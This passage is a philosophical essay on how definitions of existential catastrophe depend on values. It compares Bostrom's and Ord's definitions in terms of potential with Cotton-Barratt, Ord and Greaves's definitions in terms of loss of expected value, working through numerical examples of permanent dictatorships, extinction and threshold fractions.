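# How the definition of existential risk depends on values, and the definition by expected value

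## What has to be settled before an event can be called an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ruins humanity's whole future. Extinction is the standard example. An existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and it is now often used in discussions of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Judging whether an event has ruined the future requires some idea of what would have made that future good, and philosophers disagree about that.

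The idea behind the concept is older than the name. On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war (psychologists have since put the question to the public). He thought the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

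Count the dead and this looks like a mistake. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills only 80 million more. Parfit was counting something else. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. After the 99% war there are still people around to live through the rest of the day. (The argument leans on the survivors rebuilding. If they never could, the 99% war would already have cost much of what the total war costs.)

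Parfit noticed that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that never comes about. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (science, the arts, and progress towards a just world), would mourn the lost achievements, since the highest ones probably lie in future centuries. *High risk, low reward*, a paper that goes on to dispute how valuable it is to reduce such risks, retells the story of the two wars and adds further losses, including unfinished projects and the end of every nation, culture and family.

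All these people judge extinction the same way, but they need not agree about anything else. A classical utilitarian might be quite happy with a future in which vast numbers of contented people have permanently given up science and art, while a believer in ideal goods might think that nearly everything worth having was gone.

### The wording of the two main definitions

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gave the definition that later writers quote most, which is that an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020) gave a much shorter definition in *The Precipice*. He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a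 risk that threatens that destruction.

Most of the extra words in Bostrom's version serve a purpose. "Premature" is there because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. As Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe guarantees this, and nobody is worried about an ending of that kind. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes descendants who no longer belong to the species *Homo sapiens*; Ord means the same thing by "humanity". Ord leaves out extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, so the shorter phrase already covers it. He does intend the loss to be permanent, though his one-line definition omits the word. He deliberately leaves vague how drastic the loss must be, beyond requiring that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain.

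The remaining term to settle is "desirable". Bostrom's original 2002 definition, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes alongside the later ones, referred only to curtailing the potential of intelligent life, without specifying potential for what. Humanity also has the potential for tyranny and torture, and nobody would call losing that a catastrophe. Bostrom's later wording fixes this by adding "desirable", but it leaves open what standard determines which potential is desirable.

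Convergence Analysis, a research group, also complains that writers confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. Its example is a paper on pandemics whose authors assume that each pandemic from a certain kind of research has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Literally, this means that one pandemic in ten thousand creates some danger of extinction. The authors presumably meant that one in ten thousand causes extinction, which is a far more serious claim.

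There is a further reason to keep the two apart. Most of the dispute over values is about which events count as existential catastrophes. On some definitions, probabilities are used twice, first to help decide whether an event counts as one, and then to state how likely it is, which looks like a separate, factual matter.

### A dictatorship that never ends

Existential catastrophe is hard to define because people use the term for more than extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a short story. A totalitarian regime takes control of the whole Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and there is no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades, and the last humans die.

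If an existential catastrophe is defined only as extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this is wrong, because the takeover did most of the damage. After it, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. They want to be able to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took hold, even if nobody died that day.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value. The last, which he calls an "unrecoverable dystopia", is the hardest to identify because, unlike extinction, it depends on a judgement about value. Billions of people in such a dystopia would still fall in love, raise children and make jokes, so we have to judge how much value has been lost before we can call it an existential catastrophe.

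### Putting a value on the future

Deciding whether an event is an existential catastrophe requires a theory of value, or axiology, which is a view about which outcomes are better than others and by how much. This is different from a theory of right and wrong action. In Parfit's example, an earthquake kills thousands of people. Nobody has acted wrongly, but the outcome is bad in a way that matters to morality.

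The theory of value that comes up most often in this literature is the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On this view, it doesn't matter when people live, or whether extra wellbeing goes to existing people or comes from adding new happy people, though many philosophers think the latter does matter. Parfit's conclusion is then close to arithmetic. Bostrom supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of that number.

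In a simple example that leaves out people now alive, two possible futures each contain 50 billion people. If humanity stays free, each person has a life worth 10 units of wellbeing. Under the permanent regime, each has a life worth 2. On the total view, the free future contains 500 billion units and the regime 100 billion, so the regime is a fifth as good. Someone who cares about ideal goods might instead give the regime a value close to zero if it bans science and censors art, however many tolerable lives it contains.

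Nobody knows in advance which future will come. Expected value handles this by averaging: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose the free future has a probability of 75% and the regime 25%. On the total view the expected value is

0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 100 = 400 billion units.

The figure of 400 billion units measures how good the prospects are, not how much value either future contains, and it changes when the prospects change. Once the regime takes power permanently, the expected value drops to 100 billion, a loss of three quarters. That loss is an existential catastrophe if the threshold fraction is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

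### Why the measure starts from extinction

The loss is three quarters of the expected value if we count only the people still to come, but the total view counts everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with 3 units of wellbeing each. This adds 300 billion to every total, so the expected value is 700 billion before the takeover and 400 billion after it. The loss is still 300 billion units, but that is now only 43% of the whole. Counting people who died long before the takeover therefore means that it is no longer an existential catastrophe under a 50% threshold. Counting happy aliens in a distant galaxy would lower the percentage further.

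Greaves avoids this by defining the value of humanity's future as the amount of value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The dead and the aliens are counted whether or not humanity goes extinct, so they cancel out of the difference.

| Billions of units | Counting future people only | Counting past people too |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before the takeover | 400 | 700 |
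| Expected value after the takeover | 100 | 400 |
| Value if humanity goes extinct at once | 0 | 300 |
| Loss as a share of the whole total | 75% | 43% |
| Loss as a share of the value of humanity's future | 75% | 75% |

Temperature works the same way. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 15°C on either scale. Ratios of differences do not depend on where a scale's zero is, so we can talk about losing half of the future's value without first deciding whether an empty universe is worth nothing "in itself".

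The imagined extinction is immediate so that the baseline includes none of the future. It is painless because billions of agonising deaths would lower the baseline, making the future look more valuable merely because the alternative was worse.

None of this proves that extinction would be bad. Some people think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off without humans. On their view, humanity's future has negative value, and it is unclear what losing "a large fraction" of that value would mean. Greaves accepts that definitions that use extinction as their benchmark pick out very bad events only if early extinction is itself enormously bad, and that people who deny this will need another benchmark.

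### The choices a definition has to make

The main positions differ first over what is lost. Bostrom and Ord say it is humanity's potential, which can be understood in several ways. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it is a large fraction of expected value, and Greaves prefers a version of this that requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves also describes a definition based on the value the event actually destroys, regardless of what anyone could have expected beforehand. Another approach is to find wording that people with different values could share, either by keeping to extinction or by describing the outcome in neutral terms. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against making existential risk the sole priority. They reject the view that almost every future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and hold that people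 can do a great deal to improve the long-run future without preventing any existential catastrophe.

A loss also has to be measured against some baseline. In the toy case, the best future still open is worth 500 billion units and the expected one 400 billion, so a future worth 400 billion matches the expectation but falls a fifth short of the best. The choice of baseline matters more when the gap is larger. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. The same outcome might be a mild disappointment compared with what most people expect of the future.

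Anyone applying the definition must also decide whose values go into the sum. Bostrom says that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". He wants the ethically correct evaluation rather than any particular person's preferences, but since philosophers disagree about what that is, he works with a simplified theory on which the value of lives adds up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" stand for whatever "we care about and want in the world", without saying who "we" are. The critique *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" and regards the versions based on expected value as more abstract but very similar.

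People who agree about values can still disagree about whether an event is an existential catastrophe, because they can disagree about probabilities. Suppose a pessimist accepts every number in the toy case except one, and thought all along that the regime had a 90% chance of winning. For the pessimist, the expected value before the takeover was already only 140 billion units. The takeover reduces it to 100 billion, a loss of 29%, so under a 50% threshold the pessimist would not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe.

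The effect grows over long stretches of time. *High risk, low reward* uses a model, due to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and every century, including the present one, carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of getting through the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, and adding up the value of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of getting through it, gives

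*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. People with the same moral views can disagree about which estimate is right, so a definition by expected value has to specify which probabilities it uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, while Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports.

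## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

Bostrom and Ord both base their definitions on potential, which is roughly what humanity, or whatever succeeds it, could still achieve. Neither definition mentions probabilities. The main argument for defining existential catastrophe by potential is that people can protect humanity's potential before they know how best to use it.

Bostrom thinks that current ideas about value may well be confused, and that people may be unable even to imagine the best outcomes. If so, it makes sense to leave the question of what is valuable to our successors (economists call the benefit of waiting "option value"). He wants those successors to have better judgement than we do, more ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and values that have not been corrupted in the meantime. The last condition is less neutral than the others, since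 people who disagree about values will also disagree about which changes count as corruption.

In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord compares the loss of potential to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child isn't suffering, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. We can see that something has gone badly wrong without knowing whether the child would have become a nurse or a violinist.

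### The Long Reflection and the reasons for protecting potential

Ord would leave the choice of a goal to a period he calls the Long Reflection. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Then "we will have room to breathe", as Ord puts it in a passage quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. People could take their time deciding which future would make the best use of humanity's potential. Until they had decided, they would hold off on ambitious projects that might be irreversible, such as settling space. According to a summary of the proposal reproduced by the economist Robin Hanson (2021), Ord puts the length of this period at "centuries (or more)", and other writers suggest up to millions of years.

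In *Existential risk*, a chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives several reasons to protect humanity's potential even if nobody yet knows what it is for, and a reader can accept some without the others. An existential catastrophe might kill everyone now alive. It would take away what future generations could have had, and it would betray past generations, whose work would come to nothing. Running the risk also shows a lack of civilisational virtues such as prudence. And if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, the loss of humanity might matter on a cosmic scale. Bostrom similarly appeals to the past when he says that we do not want to be "the failing link in the chain of generations".

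The variety of reasons for valuing humanity's potential is a good reply to critics who think that talk of potential covertly assumes total utilitarianism. But which events count as existential catastrophes depends partly on which of these reasons one accepts. For example, if our successors were blissfully happy but had forgotten every language, song and scientific result of the past, someone who cares about future wellbeing might be satisfied, while someone who thinks we owe something to our ancestors might be horrified.

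Prudence is also a quality of agents that make decisions. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari doubts that humanity is such an agent, because it has no procedure for making group decisions. The Long Reflection seems to need such a procedure.

Maheshwari also describes the philosopher James Lenman's objection to Ord's picture of humanity as a young person with most of life still ahead. The objection is that humanity is in its childhood if it lasts another million years, but in its old age if it ends tomorrow. Maheshwari imagines Ord replying that humanity's goal is to fulfil its potential, so extinction tomorrow would be like the death of an infant. That reply works only for people who already accept that there is a potential to fulfil.

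### Bostrom's four classes and technological maturity

Bostrom says more than Ord about what the potential consists of. He defines four classes of existential catastrophe in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation can produce nearly as much, and control nature nearly as fully, as it ever feasibly could. A mature civilisation could probably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It counts as mature even if it does none of these things, as long as it easily could.

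| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A pandemic leaves no survivors |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable global regime blocks new technology for good |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Machines without consciousness replace people |
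| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them permanently | Hostile aliens defeat a flourishing civilisation |

Technology has this role because it can serve many ends. Happy lives, works of art and scientific discoveries all use energy and materials. Mature technology would let a civilisation use these more efficiently and gather far more of them from other star systems. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually control. A delay of several million years, which he calls "brief" on that scale, matters much less than whether the civilisation is on a good track when it sets out.

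Bostrom describes extinction and permanent stagnation as purely descriptive classes, since anyone can in principle check whether humanity died out or got stuck. Suppose people live contentedly as farmers for a billion years and never want advanced technology. This is permanent stagnation, but his main definition also requires the destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* development. Whether that has happened depends on whether the missing technology would have made things better, and an admirer of the simple life would say that it wouldn't. Bostrom leaves some room for this answer, because he says his definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, although he expects that most would be. Even so, using technological maturity as the standard already favours some values over others.

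Calling a future a flawed realisation requires an explicit value judgement. "Dismally" flawed means that the future achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right. Bostrom divides flawed realisations into two types. In an "unconsummated" realisation, humanity never puts its technology to good use. For example, there may be vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could be, or very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient. In an "ephemeral" realisation, things start well but are bound to decay, perhaps because humanity has split into rival factions that can never reunite.

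Bostrom expects general agreement that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with advanced technology unused, would be a dismal failure. Other cases are much less clear. He suggests in footnotes that a mature civilisation that does nothing for suffering wild animals could also count as a flawed realisation, if helping them is an important value. People with different values might therefore disagree about whether the same prosperous future is a success or an existential catastrophe.

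### Three readings of "potential"

To say that an event destroyed most of humanity's potential, we need a way to tell how much there was before and how much is left. In a note that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord declines to define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures, since otherwise the loss of future genocides would be part of what makes extinction bad. This helps, but we still need a way to combine many good futures, some of them very unlikely, into a single amount that an event can reduce.

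Greaves tests three definitions of humanity's potential, two of which Ord considers in his note. The simplest is the value of the best future still possible. Potential in this sense can fall as options close, but it can never rise, because a future that is already impossible stays impossible. For example, someone who skips a party may permanently lose the life they would have had with a person they would have met there.

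This definition has a problem because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. The two people might meet some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. The chance is extremely small but not zero, so the best possible future is still possible and, by this definition, extinction has destroyed no potential. Restricting the definition to realistic possibilities would bring in the probabilities it had left out, because how realistic a possibility is depends on how probable it is.

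Greaves's second objection is based on a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but somebody still has about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Since the best future remains possible, the takeover has not reduced humanity's potential. Yet anyone who would make great sacrifices to prevent an inescapable regime would surely do almost as much to prevent this one.

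Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used a similar example against Bostrom's definition. They thought it wrong to deny that such a takeover is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, because then the loss wasn't permanent. They concluded that "potential isn't binary" and switched to expected value. Five years later, in *The Precipice*, Ord again defined existential catastrophe by potential, but with a proviso, which Convergence Analysis quotes, that potential can count as destroyed even where "some remote chance of recovery" remains. This gives the right answer about the escape hatch, but it makes the definition depend on how probable recovery is.

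The second reading Greaves considers is therefore expected value itself. In the earlier example, the free future was worth 500 billion units and the regime 100 billion, and the expected value before the takeover was 400 billion. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is

0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 100 = 104 billion units.

The takeover destroys 74% of the expected value. It would destroy 75% if escape were impossible, so a small chance of escape makes only a small difference, as it should.

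The remaining proposal is closer to the ordinary use of "potential". A gifted pupil who never does any work still has potential, because the word refers to what the pupil could do with some effort. Similarly, humanity's potential might be the expected value of its future if it follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this proposal, arguing that people fear many existential catastrophes precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well. For example, assuming that everyone does the right thing rules out permanent dictatorships.

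The objection is strongest for regimes that depend on people. If the dictators are part of humanity, the best course after the takeover is for them to give up power, so the potential is still 500 billion units. The objection is weaker for a regime that even the dictators can't dismantle, because it is enforced by machines that no one can switch off. If there is only a 1% chance of escape even if everyone behaves perfectly, the potential falls to 104 billion units. On this reading, whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the rulers could still step down, even if there is no chance that they will. We could exclude the rulers from "humanity", but then we would have to decide whose good behaviour to assume.

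| What "potential" means | Before the takeover (billions of units) | After it, with a 1% chance of escape | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best future still possible | 500 | 500 | None |
| Expected value | 400 | 104 | 74% |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can, and the rulers could step down | 500 | 500 | None |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can, and nobody could end the regime | 500 | 104 | 79% |

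Greaves concludes that defining existential catastrophe by potential is not wrong in principle, but that, on the reading that works, the definition is theoretically equivalent to one that uses expected value. It would then be less confusing to say "expected value". Greaves doesn't present this argument as conclusive, since it covers three readings and someone might propose a fourth.

### Permanence and keeping the choice open

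The word "potential" emphasizes permanence. Ord writes that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures", but an enormous loss of value can happen without such lock-in. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, this century, creates more people than are expected to live after 2200, all of whom live in constant torment. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life goes back to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but humanity's prospects in 2200 would be as good as ever.

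Someone who thinks in terms of potential can call this an enormous atrocity without calling it an existential catastrophe. Greaves, who regards the case as unrealistic, gets the same result by requiring that the loss of expected value be permanent. But taken strictly, this requirement means that a takeover with a 1% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe only if the escape never happens, and nobody could be sure of that until the end of history. A workable version must require only that the loss will very probably be permanent.

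A defender of potential can also insist that humanity keep its choice of future open. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. He thinks making a wish would be a serious existential risk even if everyone agreed on it, since the future they picked might look wonderful but turn out to be dismally flawed. A believer in expected value can agree, by taking into account the chance that everyone is wrong about what is good. But a defender of potential might add that it matters who chooses, so even a good future would be worth less if a benevolent dictator had imposed it. Bostrom says in his footnotes that humanity would ideally also be able to choose its own end, by keeping the means of "collective euthanasia" in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured it.

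The hardest cases are free choices that rule out any later choice. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, counts some "desired dystopias" as existential catastrophes, including worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. The believers may have chosen their world freely and be happy in it. To say that they destroyed humanity's potential, we have to believe either that no generation may decide for all later ones, or that this generation decided badly. The second claim requires a view about what a good future would have been.

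## Existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value because two simpler definitions handle dictatorships badly. In one of their examples, a dictatorship lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano drives humanity extinct. A definition by extinction places the catastrophe at the eruption, thousands of years too late. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so it is unclear whether it covers a regime that leaves a slight chance of escape.

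They therefore dropped the word "permanent" and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, the takeover counts as soon as it happens, even if humanity later escapes, because it makes a good future much less likely. If escape later becomes impossible, they count that as a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost.

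### The inequality and the threshold fraction

Greaves refines the definition by specifying that the value in question is that "of the future of humanity", which keeps the past and distant aliens out of the sum. In plain symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)].

E(now) is the expected value of the world as things stand. E(C) is its expected value if C happens, so the left side is the expected value lost through C. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future. α is the threshold fraction, a number below 1.

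Greaves suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary because the concept of existential catastrophe is similarly vague. Ord's requirement that "very little" of humanity's potential remain fits 90% better than 50%.

The expected values depend on whose probabilities we use, which is a separate dispute, and on a theory of decision. Greaves uses expected value because it is the orthodox choice, and says that people who prefer another way of valuing uncertain prospects can use that instead. For example, someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes could keep the inequality and change only how E is calculated.

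The inequality also requires an estimate of how good the future looks now. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on the danger of AI systems taking power from humans, mentions this as a drawback of definitions by expected value. The report uses a looser definition, an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop", and invites readers to substitute their own definition. The looser definition doesn't require a value for E(now), but deciding which paths are realistic still takes some judgement about probability.

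### A takeover in numbers

Suppose that humanity's future has an expected value of 100 before a takeover, on a scale where immediate extinction is 0. After the takeover there is a 5% chance that humanity escapes and gets back to a future worth 100, and a 95% chance of a future worth 1. The expected value is now

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95.

The takeover has reduced the expected value by 94%, so it is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. If the regime then perfects its surveillance and escape becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 5.95 to 1, a loss of 83%. This second loss is another existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%, but not at 90%.

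In absolute terms, the takeover reduced expected value by 94.05 units, nineteen times as much as the end of hope, which reduced it by 4.95. Both can be existential catastrophes because we compare each loss with the expected value that remained just before it. Changing only the chance of escape shows that this can give odd results.

| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Loss from the takeover | Further loss if escape becomes impossible |
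|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| 5% | 5.95 | 94.1% | 83.2% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 49.5% | 98.0% |

With a 10% chance of escape and a threshold of 90%, the later loss of that chance is an existential catastrophe but the takeover is not, even though the takeover reduces expected value by 89.1 units and the later loss reduces it by only 9.9. Comparisons of dangers should therefore consider how much each would reduce expected value, as well as whether it passes the threshold.

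Cotton-Barratt and Ord's conclusion that there are two catastrophes also depends on how bad the regime is. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of escape, the expected value under the regime was 104 billion units. When that chance disappears, the expected value drops to 100 billion, a loss of less than 4%, which is not an existential catastrophe on any reasonable threshold. Losing the chance of escape is a second catastrophe only if life under the regime is worth little compared with the expected value of that chance.

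"A slight chance of escape" must mean a slight chance over the whole of the future. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in each century would last a hundred centuries on average, which would be appalling for the people living under it. But if humanity would otherwise have a million years ahead of it, and returns to normal when the regime falls, the expected loss is only about 1% of the future's value.

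The definition also refers to "an event", which is a problem when a loss happens in stages. Suppose that four events in a row each destroy 40% of the remaining expected value. The expected value falls from 100 to 60, 36, 21.6 and finally about 13. No single event reaches a threshold of 50%, but together they destroy about 87%. Convergence Analysis thinks that existential catastrophes can be slow and even happen without anyone noticing. We can include such cases by treating all four events as one long event, but then whether something counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how we divide history into events.

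### Small chances of enormous value

After Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their report on the forum LessWrong in 2015, one reader objected to the definition because an unlikely outcome of enormous value can make up most of an expected value. An event that rules out this outcome would then be an existential catastrophe, even though the outcome was unlikely anyway.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99% chance of a future worth 10. The expected value is 109.9. If something removes the 1% chance, so that the future is certain to be worth 10, the expected value falls by about 91%, even though the future would very probably have been worth 10 anyway.

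Someone in the discussion replied that Bostrom has exactly this kind of case in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but that chance accounts for much of the future's expected value, so losing it would be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on to live good lives. This reply will satisfy people who already accept that a small chance of something vast can outweigh everything else. Others can take the example as a reason to replace expected value with a measure that gives less weight to such chances, as Greaves allows.

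### Losses of more than 100%

Greaves defines the value of humanity's future so that immediate and painless extinction would mean losing exactly 100% of it. The loss from an actual extinction might be slightly larger if the deaths were painful, or slightly smaller if extinction came after another few good centuries.

Some futures are much worse than extinction. Suppose that under the regime most people have lives of such misery that the future is worth −20. If nobody can escape, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to −20, a loss of 120 units, or 120%. This sounds impossible, because nobody can lose more than the whole of a cake. But an investor who borrows money to buy shares can lose more than the original stake and end up in debt. The inequality sets no upper limit, so it covers these cases without any special provision. (It does stop working properly if the expected value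 was already negative before the event.)

A future with a lot of suffering isn't always worse than extinction, though. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post about how these terms overlap, quotes an example in which a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. If each region of suffering cancels out an equal region of happiness, this universe is half as good as a completely happy one and far better than an empty one. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the universe is no better than extinction, and ending up in it would mean losing at least 100% of expected value.

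### Why not go by what actually happens?

To use expected value is to judge an event *ex ante*, by the prospects it leaves. One could instead judge it *ex post*, by what actually follows. Greaves considers an *ex post* definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *actual* value of humanity's future.

For the takeover with a 5% chance of escape, the two definitions give almost the same existential risk. On the ex ante definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe. On the ex post definition, it is one unless humanity escapes, so people living through it can say only that it has a 95% probability of being one. If there is a 10% chance that the takeover happens, the existential risk from it is 10% on the ex ante definition and 9.5% on the ex post one, a difference too small to matter to anyone deciding how hard to work to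 prevent it.

The two definitions differ more over disasters that humanity survives. When a reader in the LessWrong discussion asked for a past example of an existential catastrophe, another suggested the ancient eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia, which they thought had left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans (scientists dispute this). The first reader doubted that most expected value had been lost, since humanity had plainly recovered. The reply was that if extinction was very likely at the time, most of the expected value was lost at that time, and the first reader accepted this. Under the ex post definition, Toba would have been a very narrow escape, not an existential catastrophe.

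Greaves worries that the ex post definition covers far too much. Suppose I help somebody cross the road. This slightly changes when that person gets home, which changes when they conceive a child, and so which child they have. A century later, one of that child's descendants sets up a permanent world dictatorship. My help caused the loss of most of the value of humanity's future, so under the ex post definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it more natural to say that a harmless act led unpredictably to another event that was an existential catastrophe.

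She doesn't think this refutes the definition. It doesn't follow that anyone should go to great lengths to avoid helping people across roads, because *not* helping is equally likely to lead to a dictatorship. The result is "arguably a little strange", but it does no obvious harm.

One might try to avoid this strange result by counting only the harm within the event itself. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of the event, whereas helping someone across a road involves nothing bad. Greaves rejects this restriction because it would also exclude the standard examples. Nearly all the value that humanity loses through extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the long future afterwards, however terrible the event itself is.

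We could instead require that the event lead fairly predictably to the loss. But a predictable loss of value is close to a loss of expected value, so Greaves thinks it may be simpler to use expected value from the start. She still keeps the ex post definition as a legitimate alternative.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition doesn't require a permanent loss, so it can include Greaves's example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people to torture and then dies. If the victims all die before 2200 and their lives are worth −100 in total, while everything after 2200 has an expected value of 100, the crime reduces expected value by as much as losing everything after 2200 would.

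Greaves excludes the case by adding the word "permanent". She does so for a practical reason, to focus attention on the dangers that actually worry people, which would make things worse for the whole of the future. She admits that a narrower definition is more informative but less widely applicable. An even narrower one could require, for instance, that the catastrophe come from badly managed new technology.

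The extra word has a drawback. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to include the takeover with a slight chance of escape because we should avoid it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. The sadist's crime is as bad as extinction by the same measure, so someone who accepts their reasoning has no obvious reason to exclude it, except that it is unlikely to happen.

"Permanent" is also easy to misread. As Greaves notes, the sadist's damage is permanent in one sense, since it will always be true that the future, counted from the 2020s, lost most of its expected value. To exclude the case, we have to ask, for each later date, whether the future *from that date onwards* has lost a large fraction of its expected value. The future from 2200 onwards has lost none because of the sadist.

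This test can also handle the takeover that leaves a 5% chance of escape. If we use the probabilities at the time of the takeover, the expected value from every later date onwards is much lower, because at any date humanity will probably still be under the regime. The takeover therefore passes the test even if humanity later escapes.

A reader commenting on Greaves welcomes the condition for another reason. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved, the loss would be temporary. The reader puts the chance that no such species would appear after an extinction like that of the dinosaurs at only 0.05%, using a formula in which one takes 132 million years to evolve on average and has a billion years in which to do it. But if these figures are right, the condition isn't needed here. Greaves counts any intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth as "humanity", and a gap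 of 132 million years is only 13% of a billion, so the loss of expected value would probably be too small anyway. (Greaves and William MacAskill, in a passage the reader quotes, think the chance of humanity evolving again is tiny.)

### How much the word "value" has to carry

Another complaint in the LessWrong discussion was that the definition "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'", which people understand in very different ways. The reader who made it argued that, for Christians, a discovery that proved Christianity to be a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. Whether humanity has gone extinct, by contrast, doesn't depend on anybody's state of mind.

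Someone replied that people can value different things and still talk clearly about expected value, as long as they tell each other what they value. If the discovery really would be such a great loss to Christians, a non-Christian might even have a reason to keep it from them. The reply shows that the definition can be clear once someone specifies the values. But people with different values may still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes, and the first reader was asking whether we should accept a definition that allows this disagreement.

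Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that their definition depends on values. They say in the discussion that value is "deliberately subjective", and that what counts as an existential catastrophe *should* depend on one's moral framework, though their definition isn't tied to any particular one. They add that "value" plays the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition. They also concede that defining existential catastrophe as extinction has the advantage of avoiding this dependence. In the report itself, they recommend using the term "extinction risk" wherever it will do.

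The comparison with Bostrom is fair in that both definitions require a view about what is good, but the definition by expected value requires a more precise one. We may be able to say that a regime has destroyed humanity's potential for desirable development just by recognising that every future still possible is dismal. To say that it has destroyed 94% of the expected value, we need to know how much better one future is than another. Someone who is sure that a free civilisation is better than a contented but censored one, and that both are better than extinction, may have no idea whether the censored one is worth 80% as much as the free one or 8%. Without some estimate, that person can't tell whether a change from the free civilisation to the censored one is an existential catastrophe.

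## Existential hope: large gains in expected value

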